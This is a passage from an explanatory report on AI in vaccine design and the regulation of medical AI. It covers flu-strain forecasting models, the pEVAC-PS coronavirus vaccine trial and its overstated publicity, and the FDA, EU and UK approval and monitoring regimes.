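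VaxSeer combines the two in a coverage score, an average of the vaccine's match with each strain, weighted by how common the strain should be:

coverage = (share of strain 1 × match with strain 1) + (share of strain 2 × match with strain 2) + …

A perfect match counts as 0, and worse matches are more negative. In this invented example, two strains circulate and there are two candidate vaccines:

| | Match with strain 1 | Match with strain 2 | Coverage if strain 1 causes 70% of cases | Coverage if strain 1 causes 50% of cases |
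|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | −0.2 | −3.0 | −1.04 | −1.60 |
| Vaccine B | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.20 | −1.00 |

For vaccine A in the third column, the sum is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−3.0) = −1.04. Vaccine A is the better choice if strain 1 causes 70% of cases, but vaccine B is better if that share is below about 66%. A small error in the forecast can therefore change which vaccine is chosen, even when the laboratory predictions are perfect.

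The choice of score also affects which vaccine is favoured. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *VirPLM*, count the share of circulating viruses less than two units away from the vaccine strain, where each unit is a halving in the antibody test. If the invented figures use the same units, vaccine A covers only strain 1, or 70% of cases, while vaccine B covers both strains, so the same 70% forecast favours vaccine B.

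The MIT team tested VaxSeer on ten past seasons, scoring each choice using antibody tests and the strains that had circulated. For the H3N2 subtype, VaxSeer's choice scored higher than WHO's in nine of the ten seasons. If the two were equally good, that would happen by chance only about once in 100 tries. For H1N1, VaxSeer did as well as or better than WHO in six seasons and worse in four, which is no real evidence of an advantage. In 2016, VaxSeer picked a strain that WHO didn't choose until the following year.

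The test favours VaxSeer somewhat, because the developers built it to maximise this kind of score, while WHO's experts also have to consider whether manufacturers can grow a strain. VaxSeer doesn't account for manufacturing, people's previous infections or any viral protein except one. Nobody received VaxSeer's alternative vaccines, so the higher scores don't prove that fewer people would have fallen ill. The scores rose and fell with the measured effectiveness of real vaccines, which supports using the scores, but many other factors also affect protection.

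In *FluEvoFormer*, Agarwal, Yogarayan and Sayeed (2026) got similar results with a newer model, which beat WHO's choices in nine of ten H3N2 seasons and seven of ten H1N1 seasons. Both models used antibody measurements from the same London institute, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first. The gains were modest. In the 2019–20 season, for example, the H3N2 score rose from 0.661 to 0.701.

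A better test is to predict the strains before making the vaccine. *Predictive evolutionary modelling for influenza virus by site-based dynamics of mutations* reports a partial test of this kind for another model, beth-1. The strains predicted with beth-1 matched later viruses at least as well as the current vaccine did, including in tests on immunised mice. A WHO spokesman told CIDRAP News, the news service of an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that WHO is exploring AI but still relies on experts where knowledge of the virus is incomplete. For now, these models are best used to give those experts extra candidates to test, particularly for H3N2.

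### The risk of misuse

Software that predicts how viruses escape antibodies, or that designs new proteins, could in principle help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. FluEvoFormer generates plausible future flu variants to test vaccine candidates against, and Agarwal and colleagues published only summary statistics, not the sequences. Withholding the sequences offers limited protection if others can build a similar generator from public data. Biosecurity specialists have therefore proposed restricting access to the most sensitive models and data, testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and having companies that make DNA to order screen their orders and customers. Screening applies whichever software produced the design, because a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, but it works only if nearly all suppliers take part.

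### Whether AI produced the fast COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists released the coronavirus genome on January 11, 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the sequence for their vaccine two days later, and regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines that December. A program that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened this process of about 11 months by two days.

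The mRNA sequences of the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines don't suggest an unusual design method either. Zhang and colleagues use them as examples of ordinary codon optimisation, which leaves the most stable sequences unexplored. The companies did use some machine learning. Moderna has described algorithms that help turn a protein into an mRNA sequence, and Pfizer has described software that helped its staff find errors in trial data. These tools may have saved days or weeks, but that can't explain why development took less than a year when it often takes a decade.

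Earlier research explains much more of the speed. Walls and colleagues write that trials could start quickly because developers had already built vaccine platforms, or delivery methods, for other diseases. Scientists had also studied the spike proteins of related coronaviruses for years and knew how to hold the protein in the right shape. Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped trial phases that they would normally run one after another.

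The pandemic also shortened the trials, because high infection rates produced cases faster. A trial that needs 150 cases in a comparison group of 15,000 people would reach that number in one month if 1% of the group fell ill each month, but would need ten months if only 0.1% did.

SKYCovione, the COVID-19 vaccine that depended on computational design, received its first approval about 18 months after the first mRNA vaccines. Its particle had been designed before the pandemic, and the later stages of development took most of the time.

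### Why trials and manufacturing still take years

Machine learning can save a lot of time early in vaccine research. In CIDRAP News' *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*, the immunologist Lbachir BenMohamed says it helped his team get from 15 million coronavirus sequences to a vaccine based on three proteins in about four years. The software found ten proteins that were constant across coronaviruses, and animal studies narrowed these to three. He estimates that the work would otherwise have taken three times as long, but this is his guess about his own project, without a comparison, and he is also an executive of a company involved. Human trials of the vaccine had not yet begun.

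The effect on the whole timeline is smaller. The meningococcus B team spent 18 months on sequencing and searching, out of about 15 years from the start of the project to European approval. Doing that step instantly would have shortened the timeline by about a tenth.

Software can't speed up the immune system. Trial volunteers need weeks between doses, and investigators have to wait for enough people to fall ill. Factories then have to produce every batch to the same standard. Influenza manufacturers need at least six months to make a season's doses, even though they repeat the process every year. Regulators also have to check the trial data and the manufacturing.

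Peter McCaffrey, who directs AI work at the University of Texas Medical Branch, expects more vaccine candidates to cause a "huge amplification of the bottleneck" in laboratories, because researchers still have to make each protein and test it in cells and animals.

Choosing candidates that are less likely to fail would save the most time. If each attempt takes five years and one in five succeeds, developers working on one candidate at a time need 25 years on average. If one in three succeeds, they need 15. There is plenty of room for improvement, as about 30 trials have failed to produce a vaccine against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and bloodstream infections. But Duxin Sun, who heads an institute for AI-driven drug discovery at the University of Michigan, isn't convinced that machine learning will raise success rates. He and McCaffrey see it mainly as a way to abandon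 bad ideas sooner.

Animal results don't prove that a vaccine candidate will work in people. During the search for a meningococcus B vaccine, researchers chemically altered the bacterium's sugar coating so that the immune system would recognize it. The altered version produced working antibodies in mice but not in humans. Computer-designed antigens also have to work in people, and the first human trial of pEVAC-PS, a coronavirus vaccine, began testing this.

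## pEVAC-PS: a computer-designed coronavirus vaccine in its first human trial

The viruses that caused the 2002–03 SARS epidemic and COVID-19 both belong to a group called the sarbecoviruses. Bats carry many more of them, and another could spread to people. A vaccine based on one of these viruses may protect poorly against the others, or even against later variants of the same virus. The University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax designed pEVAC-PS to protect against the whole group with a single antigen, so that a vaccine could exist before the next outbreak.

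### From virus sequences to one antigen

Vishwanath, Carnell and colleagues (2023) describe the design in *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2*. In June 2020 they downloaded the spike protein sequences of all known sarbecoviruses and lined them up with a program called MUSCLE to compare the same position in every virus. They kept only the fragment that attaches to human cells, the one SKYCovione also carries, and removed near-duplicates. They then used a second program, IQ-TREE, to build a family tree from the differences between the sequences, and a third, HyPhy, to calculate an artificial sequence as close as possible to every virus on the tree.

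This calculated antigen wasn't enough on its own. In mice, the antibodies it produced did not differ significantly from those produced by the natural SARS-CoV-2 fragment in how well they bound to any of four sarbecoviruses.

The researchers therefore altered it, using what they knew about three antibodies. Two of these, S309 and CR3022, attach to sites that hardly differ between sarbecoviruses, while B38 attaches to a site that varies a lot. In the version they chose, they copied the S309 site exactly from the SARS virus and covered part of the B38 site with a sugar molecule. The sugar was meant to direct the immune response away from the variable site and towards the shared ones. They decided where to attach it with the help of FoldX, a program that estimates how much a mutation destabilises a protein.

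Researchers tested eight designs in groups of six mice. One, T2_17, came first or second for binding to each of four viruses and became the antigen in pEVAC-PS. In guinea pigs, it produced more neutralising antibodies against SARS and two bat viruses than a near-copy of the natural SARS-CoV-2 fragment did. After four doses, rabbits also had antibodies that neutralised Omicron BA.1, a variant first identified after the team had designed the antigen. This is good evidence, in animals, that the design can work against some future mutations.

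### "Designed by AI" and "the first"

The University of Cambridge said in its press release about the trial, *New universal vaccine technology could protect us from future virus outbreaks*, that the team used machine learning to design the antigen. But Vishwanath and colleagues name no machine learning among their design methods. IQ-TREE and HyPhy fit statistical models to data, but these models describe how sequences evolve and are not trained on past examples to predict which antigens produce good antibodies. "Computer-aided" would be more accurate than "AI-designed".

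The university also says pEVAC-PS is the first vaccine with an active component "designed entirely by computer simulations" to be tested in humans. The word "entirely" is wrong, because researchers chose which antibody sites to change and used an experiment in mice to choose between the designs.

The claim to be first is also doubtful because of earlier HIV research. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory used an algorithm to design "mosaic" antigens, which combine pieces of many HIV strains. The Imbokodo trial began testing a vaccine with such antigens in 2017, in about 2,600 women in southern Africa. In August 2021 Johnson & Johnson, which made the vaccine, announced that it hadn't protected the women well enough. SKYCovione, which South Korea approved while the pEVAC-PS trial was still running, isn't quite a counterexample, because only its particle is computer-designed and its antigen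 is natural.

That vaccine also contained an ordinary HIV protein, so a very narrow version of Cambridge's claim might still hold. Watanabe points out in *AI Designed a Vaccine to Fight Every Coronavirus* that GBP511, from the University of Washington and SK bioscience, also has a claim to be the first sarbecovirus-wide vaccine in human trials.

### Thirty-nine volunteers and no control group

The trial ran in Southampton and Cambridge from December 2021 to September 2023, and Munro and colleagues published the results in the Journal of Infection in June 2026. The 39 volunteers were healthy, aged 18 to 50, and had already had two or three doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. The trial vaccine was DNA with instructions for making the antigen, and a needle-free device fired it into the skin as a fine jet of liquid. Each volunteer received two doses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 milligrams, 28 days apart.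 The investigators began with the lowest dose and checked its safety before giving higher doses.

The Brighter Side's *Universal coronavirus vaccine clears first human safety trial* reports no serious adverse events. Volunteers had 121 mild or moderate health problems besides the symptoms that investigators specifically asked about, and the investigators judged 23 of these at least possibly related to the vaccine. One person in the lowest-dose group had seven severe symptoms, which the investigators attributed to a coincidental case of COVID-19. Higher doses didn't clearly cause more side effects.

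These results justify testing the vaccine in more people, though 39 volunteers are too few to rule out less common serious reactions. The trial also had no control group, so it can't show how many of the 121 problems would have happened without the vaccine.

The original protocol, University Hospital Southampton's *Phase I Vaccine Study of pEVAC-PS* (2021), also set a target for the antibody response. The lowest dose would meet it if antibodies at least doubled in five of the first six volunteers. Under those rules, the investigators would have tested all four doses only if the response kept falling short. But they later switched to four groups of nine, so the fact that they used all four doses doesn't prove that the lower ones missed the target.

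They also relaxed the rule against past infection to exclude only people infected in the previous 180 days, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine*. Omicron had presumably made it hard to find people who had never caught the virus.

### Three significant rises in 20 comparisons

The investigators excluded participants who tested positive for COVID-19 during the trial, which left 30 people in the antibody analysis. They measured binding antibodies in all four groups against the designed antigen and the matching fragments of the original SARS-CoV-2 and SARS viruses. They measured neutralising antibodies only in the two higher-dose groups, against four harmless viruses carrying the spike proteins of different sarbecoviruses.

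| Dose | Binding to designed antigen | Binding to original SARS-CoV-2 | Binding to SARS | Neutralisation of original SARS-CoV-2 | Neutralisation of Delta | Neutralisation of Omicron BA.1 | Neutralisation of SARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mg | – | – | – | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| 0.4 mg | – | – | – | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| 0.8 mg | – | – | Unclear | – | – | Rise | – |
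| 1.2 mg | Rise | – | – | – | Rise | – | – |

(A dash means no significant rise.)

Watanabe counts one significant rise among the 12 binding comparisons and two among the eight neutralisation comparisons. The Brighter Side mentions another, in binding to SARS in the 0.8-milligram group between certain time points, which would bring the total to four.

With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if the vaccine did nothing. The pattern isn't convincing either, because the 0.8-milligram group improved against Omicron but not Delta, and the 1.2-milligram group did the reverse. Omicron was also spreading at the time, and unnoticed mild infections could have raised antibodies too. Neutralisation of SARS, the most important result for a vaccine against the whole group of viruses, didn't change at either dose.

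The investigators found a more encouraging sign when they tested blood from six volunteers against small pieces of the virus's protein. Antibodies attached to several shared regions, including the S309 site the designers had tried to emphasise. Foster notes in *Preventing the next pandemic using AI-designed vaccines* that such antibodies can protect without neutralising the virus, by recruiting other parts of the immune system. But ordinary COVID-19 vaccines also contain the S309 site, so the volunteers may already have had some of these antibodies, and nobody tested whether the antibodies protected anyone.

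### From "modest but variable" to "pandemic-proof"

Munro and colleagues described the antibody response as "modest but variable", according to pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine*. They also wrote that it didn't yet show broad or robust neutralising activity.

The institutions behind the trial were much less careful. Cambridge announced that the trial "proves the safety of an entirely new way of designing vaccines", which is too strong a claim for a trial of 39 people. The University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new ‘universal vaccine’ technology* (2026) has the same sentence with "effectiveness" in place of "safety", as does the NIHR Cambridge Clinical Research Facility's *New ‘universal vaccine’ technology could protect from future virus outbreaks*. That version is false. The trial had no control group and wasn't designed to compare how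 many people fell ill, so it can't prove that the vaccine is effective.

All three press releases also state that the vaccine triggered immune responses to bat viruses. None of the 20 comparisons involved a bat virus, so the claim presumably rests on the antibodies to shared regions. Jonathan Heeney, the Cambridge professor who led the design, said that "our vaccines will continue to provide protection" as viruses mutate. Nobody has yet shown that pEVAC-PS protects people against any virus.

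Some newspapers went further. Watanabe quotes the Scottish Sun calling the vaccine "pandemic-proof" and giving the number of volunteers as 49. Other coverage was more balanced. The Conversation's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026) repeats the doubtful claim in its headline, but says that the immune responses were modest and that a universal vaccine is still years away.

Heeney co-founded DIOSynVax and owns shares in it, and several of the trial paper's other authors also work for the company or hold shares. The First Cohort's *The AI vaccine that passed its first trial three years ago* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that the paper disclosed these interests but the publicity didn't make them prominent. The blog's suggestion that the publicity was meant to attract money for a phase 2 trial is a guess. Still, the Cambridge release mentioned the company without disclosing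 that Heeney, who praised the vaccine, partly owns it.

### Why the response was weak

The animal experiments suggest that the problem is the combination of DNA and previous vaccination. Vishwanath and colleagues gave mice the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine and then boosted them with T2_17. Mice that received T2_17 as DNA made no neutralising antibodies against SARS, while mice that received it in a weakened poxvirus did. Both groups had the same antigen and earlier vaccine, so the carrier probably made the difference. But DNA alone can't be the whole problem, because it produced neutralising antibodies against SARS in guinea pigs that had never had a coronavirus vaccine.

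Human studies of other DNA vaccines give mixed results. The review *Comparison and Analysis of Neutralizing Antibody Levels in Serum* describes an earlier SARS vaccine, also made of DNA and given without a needle. One laboratory test found neutralising antibodies in 80% of volunteers, and another found none. Those volunteers received 12 milligrams of DNA in total, five times what the highest-dose group received in the pEVAC-PS trial, so the pEVAC-PS doses may have been too small. But Clinical Trials Arena reports that a single dose of the DNA vaccine IMNN-101 raised neutralising antibodies two- to four-fold in a trial of 24 people who had already been vaccinated. DNA vaccines can therefore boost existing immunity, at least with a different formulation and antigen from those of pEVAC-PS.

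Previous immunity could also have hidden an effect. Someone who already has many antibodies has less room for a further rise, and the immune system may respond to a new antigen mostly by making more of its old antibodies. Everyone in the highest-dose group had already had a third COVID-19 vaccination, while some people in the other groups had had only two, and this difference could have hidden a benefit from higher doses. But high starting levels explain the weak response to SARS-CoV-2 better than they explain the lack of any change against SARS, which hardly any of the volunteers can have caught.

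A typical group had seven or eight people, so even a real doubling of antibodies could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The small groups explain why many comparisons weren't significant, but not why the measured rises were modest.

The antigen itself may also be at fault. It works in several animal species, but human immune systems may respond differently. Vishwanath and colleagues concede that it may also need updating. In guinea pigs that received it as mRNA, a low dose produced no neutralising antibodies against XBB.1.5, a variant first detected in late 2022, although a dose almost five times as high did.

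The most likely main cause is weak delivery by DNA in people who were already immune. This trial can't confirm that, because every volunteer received the vaccine as DNA and already had immunity.

### A trial that could separate the causes

A useful next trial would randomly assign already vaccinated adults to four groups:

| Group | Carrier | Antigen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DNA | Designed antigen |
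| 2 | mRNA | Designed antigen |
| 3 | mRNA | Matching natural fragment of SARS-CoV-2 |
| 4 | Placebo | None |

If group 2 did much better than group 1, the DNA would explain group 1's weaker results. If group 2 did no better than group 3 against SARS and bat viruses, the design would have added nothing. The placebo group would show how much infections during the trial change antibody levels. The investigators could study the effect of previous immunity by comparing volunteers who start with low and high antibody levels. They could hardly recruit people with no immunity, since almost everyone except babies has now had the virus or a vaccine.

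Such a trial wouldn't have to be huge. If individual antibody changes typically differ from the average by a factor of three, a trial with about 40 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference between them. A control group is also practical. *A phase 1 clinical trial of a multi-antigen SARS-CoV DNA vaccine* describes a placebo-controlled trial of a DNA booster that Swedish researchers ran in 2023 with 16 vaccinated adults.

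Cambridge plans a phase 2 trial in a larger and more varied population but has given no date. Watanabe puts its size at over 200 people, enough for the four groups above. If the trial only gives the same DNA vaccine to more people, it will fix the small sample size but leave the other explanations open.

Researchers could learn more from an mRNA version. In March 2022 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, agreed a $42 million partnership with DIOSynVax to develop one. In guinea pigs, two doses of T2_17 as mRNA produced more neutralising antibodies against SARS and Omicron BA.1 than the whole SARS-CoV-2 spike did, but fewer against the original SARS-CoV-2. An mRNA version would need its own small safety trial before a larger comparison.

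The company's next priority is an influenza vaccine meant to last for several seasons, according to Clinical Research News' *DIOSynVax Advances Broadly Protective Vaccine Platform with Phase 1 Proof of Concept* (2026). The company has finished the animal studies, and Heeney says manufacturing could begin in 2027 if it finds the money. Nearly every adult already has antibodies against influenza, so the human trials will also have to measure how much the vaccine adds to an existing immune response.

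## Rules for approval, updates and monitoring

Regulators treat diagnostic AI software as a product, but software used to design vaccines needs no approval. A vaccine designed with AI must pass the same human trials as any other vaccine, and these should reveal a useless or harmful antigen before the vaccine goes on sale. Diagnostic software doesn't have to go through a similar series of trials, and in the United States a test on stored images is often enough.

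### How the FDA clears AI devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in class II, for moderate risk, and reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, in its intended use, technology and test performance. A new type of device with low or moderate risk takes a route called de novo, and high-risk devices need full approval based on clinical evidence. IDx-DR took the de novo route in 2018 because no similar device was on the market. EyeArt and AEYE-DS could then use 510(k), since there was now an autonomous retinal system to compare them with.

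The FDA's public list contained 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. About three-quarters are for radiology. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that in July 2025, 1,195 of the list's 1,247 entries (96%) had come through the 510(k) pathway.

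A 510(k) application doesn't have to include a trial in patients. A 2025 study in JAMA Network Open by Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. The summaries described a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices and stated that none had been done for 24%. Of the 505 devices with a study, only 41 had a prospective one and 12 a randomised one.

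Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reports even less evidence. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. These counts are probably too low, because they depend on matching product names with trial registrations. For example, Lunde links 12 devices to published papers, although colonoscopy software alone has been tested in 44 randomised trials. But even if ten times as many devices had outcome studies, they would make up about 2% of the total.

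Comparing each device with an earlier one can also lower standards over time. If regulators accept a product that is up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before it, five such clearances could produce a product ten points less sensitive than the original. Each product would still have passed its comparison. The FDA limits this risk by setting specific testing requirements for many types of imaging software, but these don't require developers to show that patients do better.

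### Updates under a change plan

The FDA's system is designed for devices that stay much the same after clearance, but developers update AI software often. Vara updated its mammography product ten times during the PRAIM study. A significant change normally requires a new 510(k) application, which can discourage a company from fixing a known weakness.

Since 2022 American law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will test each one and what results the new version must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release those updates without applying again. The FDA published its final recommendations on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

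A plan for breast screening software might, for example, allow the company to retrain it on images from a new make of scanner. The company would have to test the new version on mammograms from hospitals that supplied no training data, including 300 with cancer, and could release it only if sensitivity fell by no more than two points and specificity didn't fall at all. Using the software on MRI scans would be outside the plan and need a new application. If sensitivity is about 90%, a test with 300 cancers can estimate it only to within about 3.4 points either way, which is more than the two-point limit. The company should therefore run the old and new versions on the same images to make the comparison more precise.

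An update that passes such a test can still change a clinic's work. The newer version of Transpara gave 5% more mammograms a score of 10 than the old one did. Under a plan that checked only overall sensitivity, this update could be approved without clinics being warned about the extra reading.

Change plans also don't cover changes that the manufacturer didn't make, such as the new mammography machines that probably contributed to the excess flags in London. Only monitoring at the hospital can catch such changes.

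### Which decision-support software is exempt

In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical advice software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, a program must meet all four conditions set out in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It must not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines. Its advice must go to a health professional, who makes the final decision. That professional must be able to check the basis for the advice without relying mainly on the software.

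The guidance includes dozens of examples. These show where the FDA draws the line:

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Marks a suspicious area on a scan | Regulated, because it analyses an image |
| Alerts staff to possible sepsis | Regulated, because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
| Lists treatment options for heart failure from clinical guidelines | Exempt if the clinician can check the basis |
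| Estimates the risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking and test results | FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules |
| Estimates the same risk for the next 24 hours | Regulated |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and past prescriptions | FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient at home | Regulated, because the user isn't a health professional and the decision is urgent |

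Nearly all the diagnostic systems in the earlier cases would therefore count as devices. The sepsis example appears to cover Epic's model, which the company sold for years without FDA clearance. But the guidance isn't legally binding, so matching one of its examples doesn't by itself take a product off the market.

The main change in the FDA's January 2026 guidance concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version generally treated such software as a device because it didn't offer the clinician a choice. The FDA now says it won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions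 with no basis in the law. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expects the change to let more products reach the market without review (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026).

The exemption relies on clinicians to catch bad advice. The FDA recognises the risk of automation bias and excludes urgent decisions because clinicians wouldn't have time to check the advice. The Pakistani experiment with deliberately wrong advice showed that clinicians don't always check properly even when they have time. An American version of Penda's AI Consult might qualify for the exemption if it explained its advice well enough, even though Penda's clinicians often kept the tool's harmful suggestions.

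### Generative AI in the United States

As of September 2026, the FDA hadn't authorised any device that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. One difficulty is that the usual tests are designed for devices with a fixed task, which a chatbot doesn't have.

In August the FDA published a discussion paper with a possible approach, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A system would first be tested on benchmarks, and the developer would then confirm its performance in clinical use. The amount of evidence and monitoring would depend on how independently the system acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A program that drafts a leaflet for a doctor to edit would need less than one that can order treatment. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

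The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets selected companies offer digital health products before authorisation while the agency learns from their use. The agency chose the first manufacturer in July (FDA, 2026). *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市* (康, 2026) reports that generative AI products from two companies, Cadence and Limbic, had joined by September. The pilot could produce much-needed evidence from ordinary patients, but only if the companies compare those patients with similar people who don't use the product, because counting satisfied users wouldn't show whether it works.

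### Two European laws for one device

In the European Union, AI medical devices must comply with both medical device law and the AI Act. Under device law, independent organisations called notified bodies check most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. The AI Act classes a medical device as high-risk if device law requires such a check and the device either is an AI system or depends on one for safety. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that a political agreement in May 2026 settled the long dispute about whether both laws apply. The notified body can examine both sets of requirements in one procedure, so a manufacturer doesn't need two separate assessments.

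The AI Act requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that represent the intended patients as well as possible, and to check the data for biases that could harm them. The data must also suit the setting where the system will be used. A tuberculosis system trained only on data from young adults without HIV would be hard to justify in a clinic where many patients are old or have HIV.

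The Act also requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training. The required oversight depends on the risk and on how independently the system works, so the Act doesn't require a doctor to approve every result. An autonomous retinal system could comply if, for example, trained staff reviewed samples of its results and could switch it off.

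After sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs. Device law already requires such monitoring, but the AI Act also requires the system to log its operation automatically, which can help investigators reconstruct what went wrong.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, set two new dates for high-risk systems. The duties will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned. They will apply to a separate list of sensitive uses from December 2, 2027. That list includes emergency triage of patients, so IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* is right to warn that the earlier date may apply to some medical devices.

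In its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, welcomed the delay but noted that companies would still face parallel requirements. Notified bodies may need a new official designation before they can assess devices under the AI Act. In *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, Team-NB complains that governments have let almost two years pass without setting up the process. If too few assessors are ready by 2028, even good products could have to wait for assessment.

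In December 2025 the European Commission made a further proposal that could remove most of the new duties before they begin. It would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act, so that the Act would apply to them only to a limited extent, as Osborne Clarke explains. The high-risk requirements would then affect devices only if the Commission added them through a further legal act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The European Parliament sought the same move in the Digital Omnibus, but the final agreement left it out. Having one law instead of two would save work, but device law has no equally detailed rules on training data or human oversight, so patients would lose that protection until the Commission restored it.

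### Britain's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a test programme called AI Airlock, in which developers, regulators and health service staff work together on real products to find out where existing rules don't fit and what evidence would fill the gaps. The first group, announced in December 2024, included software that drafts part of a radiology report and a tool from Newton's Tree that monitors other AI systems for a decline in performance. The MHRA chose seven more technologies for a second round in 2025. Joining the programme doesn't mean a product is approved, and because the programme covers few products, its main value is in improving the rules.

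British law still lets manufacturers certify some medical software themselves. The MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator, wants to move much of this software into higher risk classes that require an independent check. It has also proposed indefinitely accepting devices with European approval and creating a faster route for devices approved by certain other foreign regulators. Its 2024 policy statement on that route excluded AI software cleared by comparison with an earlier device. This would rule out most American AI products, which were cleared that way through the 510(k) process.

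Stricter monitoring rules for all medical devices took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. That September the MHRA set up a national commission, led by the ophthalmologist Alastair Denniston, to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. Its remit includes how to monitor products after sale and who is responsible when they cause harm.

### What recalls and incident reports miss

A 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum by Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices cleared in the United States. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls.

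A recall often involves only a software fix from the manufacturer, so it doesn't necessarily mean that patients came to harm or that hospitals stopped using the product. The FDA's list also includes scanners that contain some AI, and their recalls can involve hardware. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse or more widely used, or the companies may be better at finding faults. Such differences could also partly explain the link between recalls and missing validation. Still, the number of early recalls suggests that some faults could have been found before sale.

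Recalls also can't reveal problems that nobody looks for, such as poor performance in particular groups. Of the 505 devices with a clinical study in Windecker's review, only 29% had results by sex and 23% had results by age. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues published an earlier review of 692 devices in 2024 and found that only 3.6% of the FDA's summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people tested. Companies may have submitted more data to the FDA than it published, but hospitals can't use unpublished data when choosing a product.

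A more basic weakness of incident reports is that they depend on someone noticing the failure. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. This works fairly well when a pump breaks. But when software misses a cancer, the result looks normal until the patient falls ill, and by then few people will think of the software.

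Suppose 20 hospitals each screen 5,000 women with the same product, and an update lowers its sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If six in every 1,000 women have cancer, the software misses 60 more cancers in total but only three more at each hospital, which staff could easily attribute to chance. The hospitals may file no incident reports, although anyone who combined their data would see the problem.

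The reports that do exist are often uninformative. In 2024 Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI. Another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues examined reports on about 950 devices and found the reporting system inadequate for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective, partly because its categories suit broken equipment better than software whose accuracy falls when the patient population changes.

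In September 2025 the FDA asked for ideas on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, and the US Congress has since ordered it to report whether it needs new legal powers to do this. The agency's guidance on managing these devices throughout their lifetime is still a draft.

### Lighter or stricter review

In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let companies that already had clearance for certain kinds of radiology software launch further products of the same kind without a new 510(k). In return, the companies would have to monitor the products actively, publish more information and train users, according to Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai submits FDA petition to increase US access to innovative radiology AI*. They would still have other duties, such as reporting incidents.

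Patients lose out if a useful product sits in a queue, and repeated applications take up time that reviewers could use for riskier devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules could delay access and discourage investment. Some in the industry also think that existing law is flexible enough.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover more than small improvements. It argued that a company could launch an entirely new product, built on different data and methods, because an earlier one had passed review. Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition, and the FDA rejected it on April 1, 2026.

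Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes the agency's reasons, the most telling of which comes from its own files. Over several years, the FDA put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of detection or diagnosis software, each time partly because of problems with test methods or results. Many of the applicants already had clearance for similar software. The FDA has an interest in defending its own reviews, and some of the problems may have been minor. But the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that one clearance shows a company can be trusted to test its next product properly.

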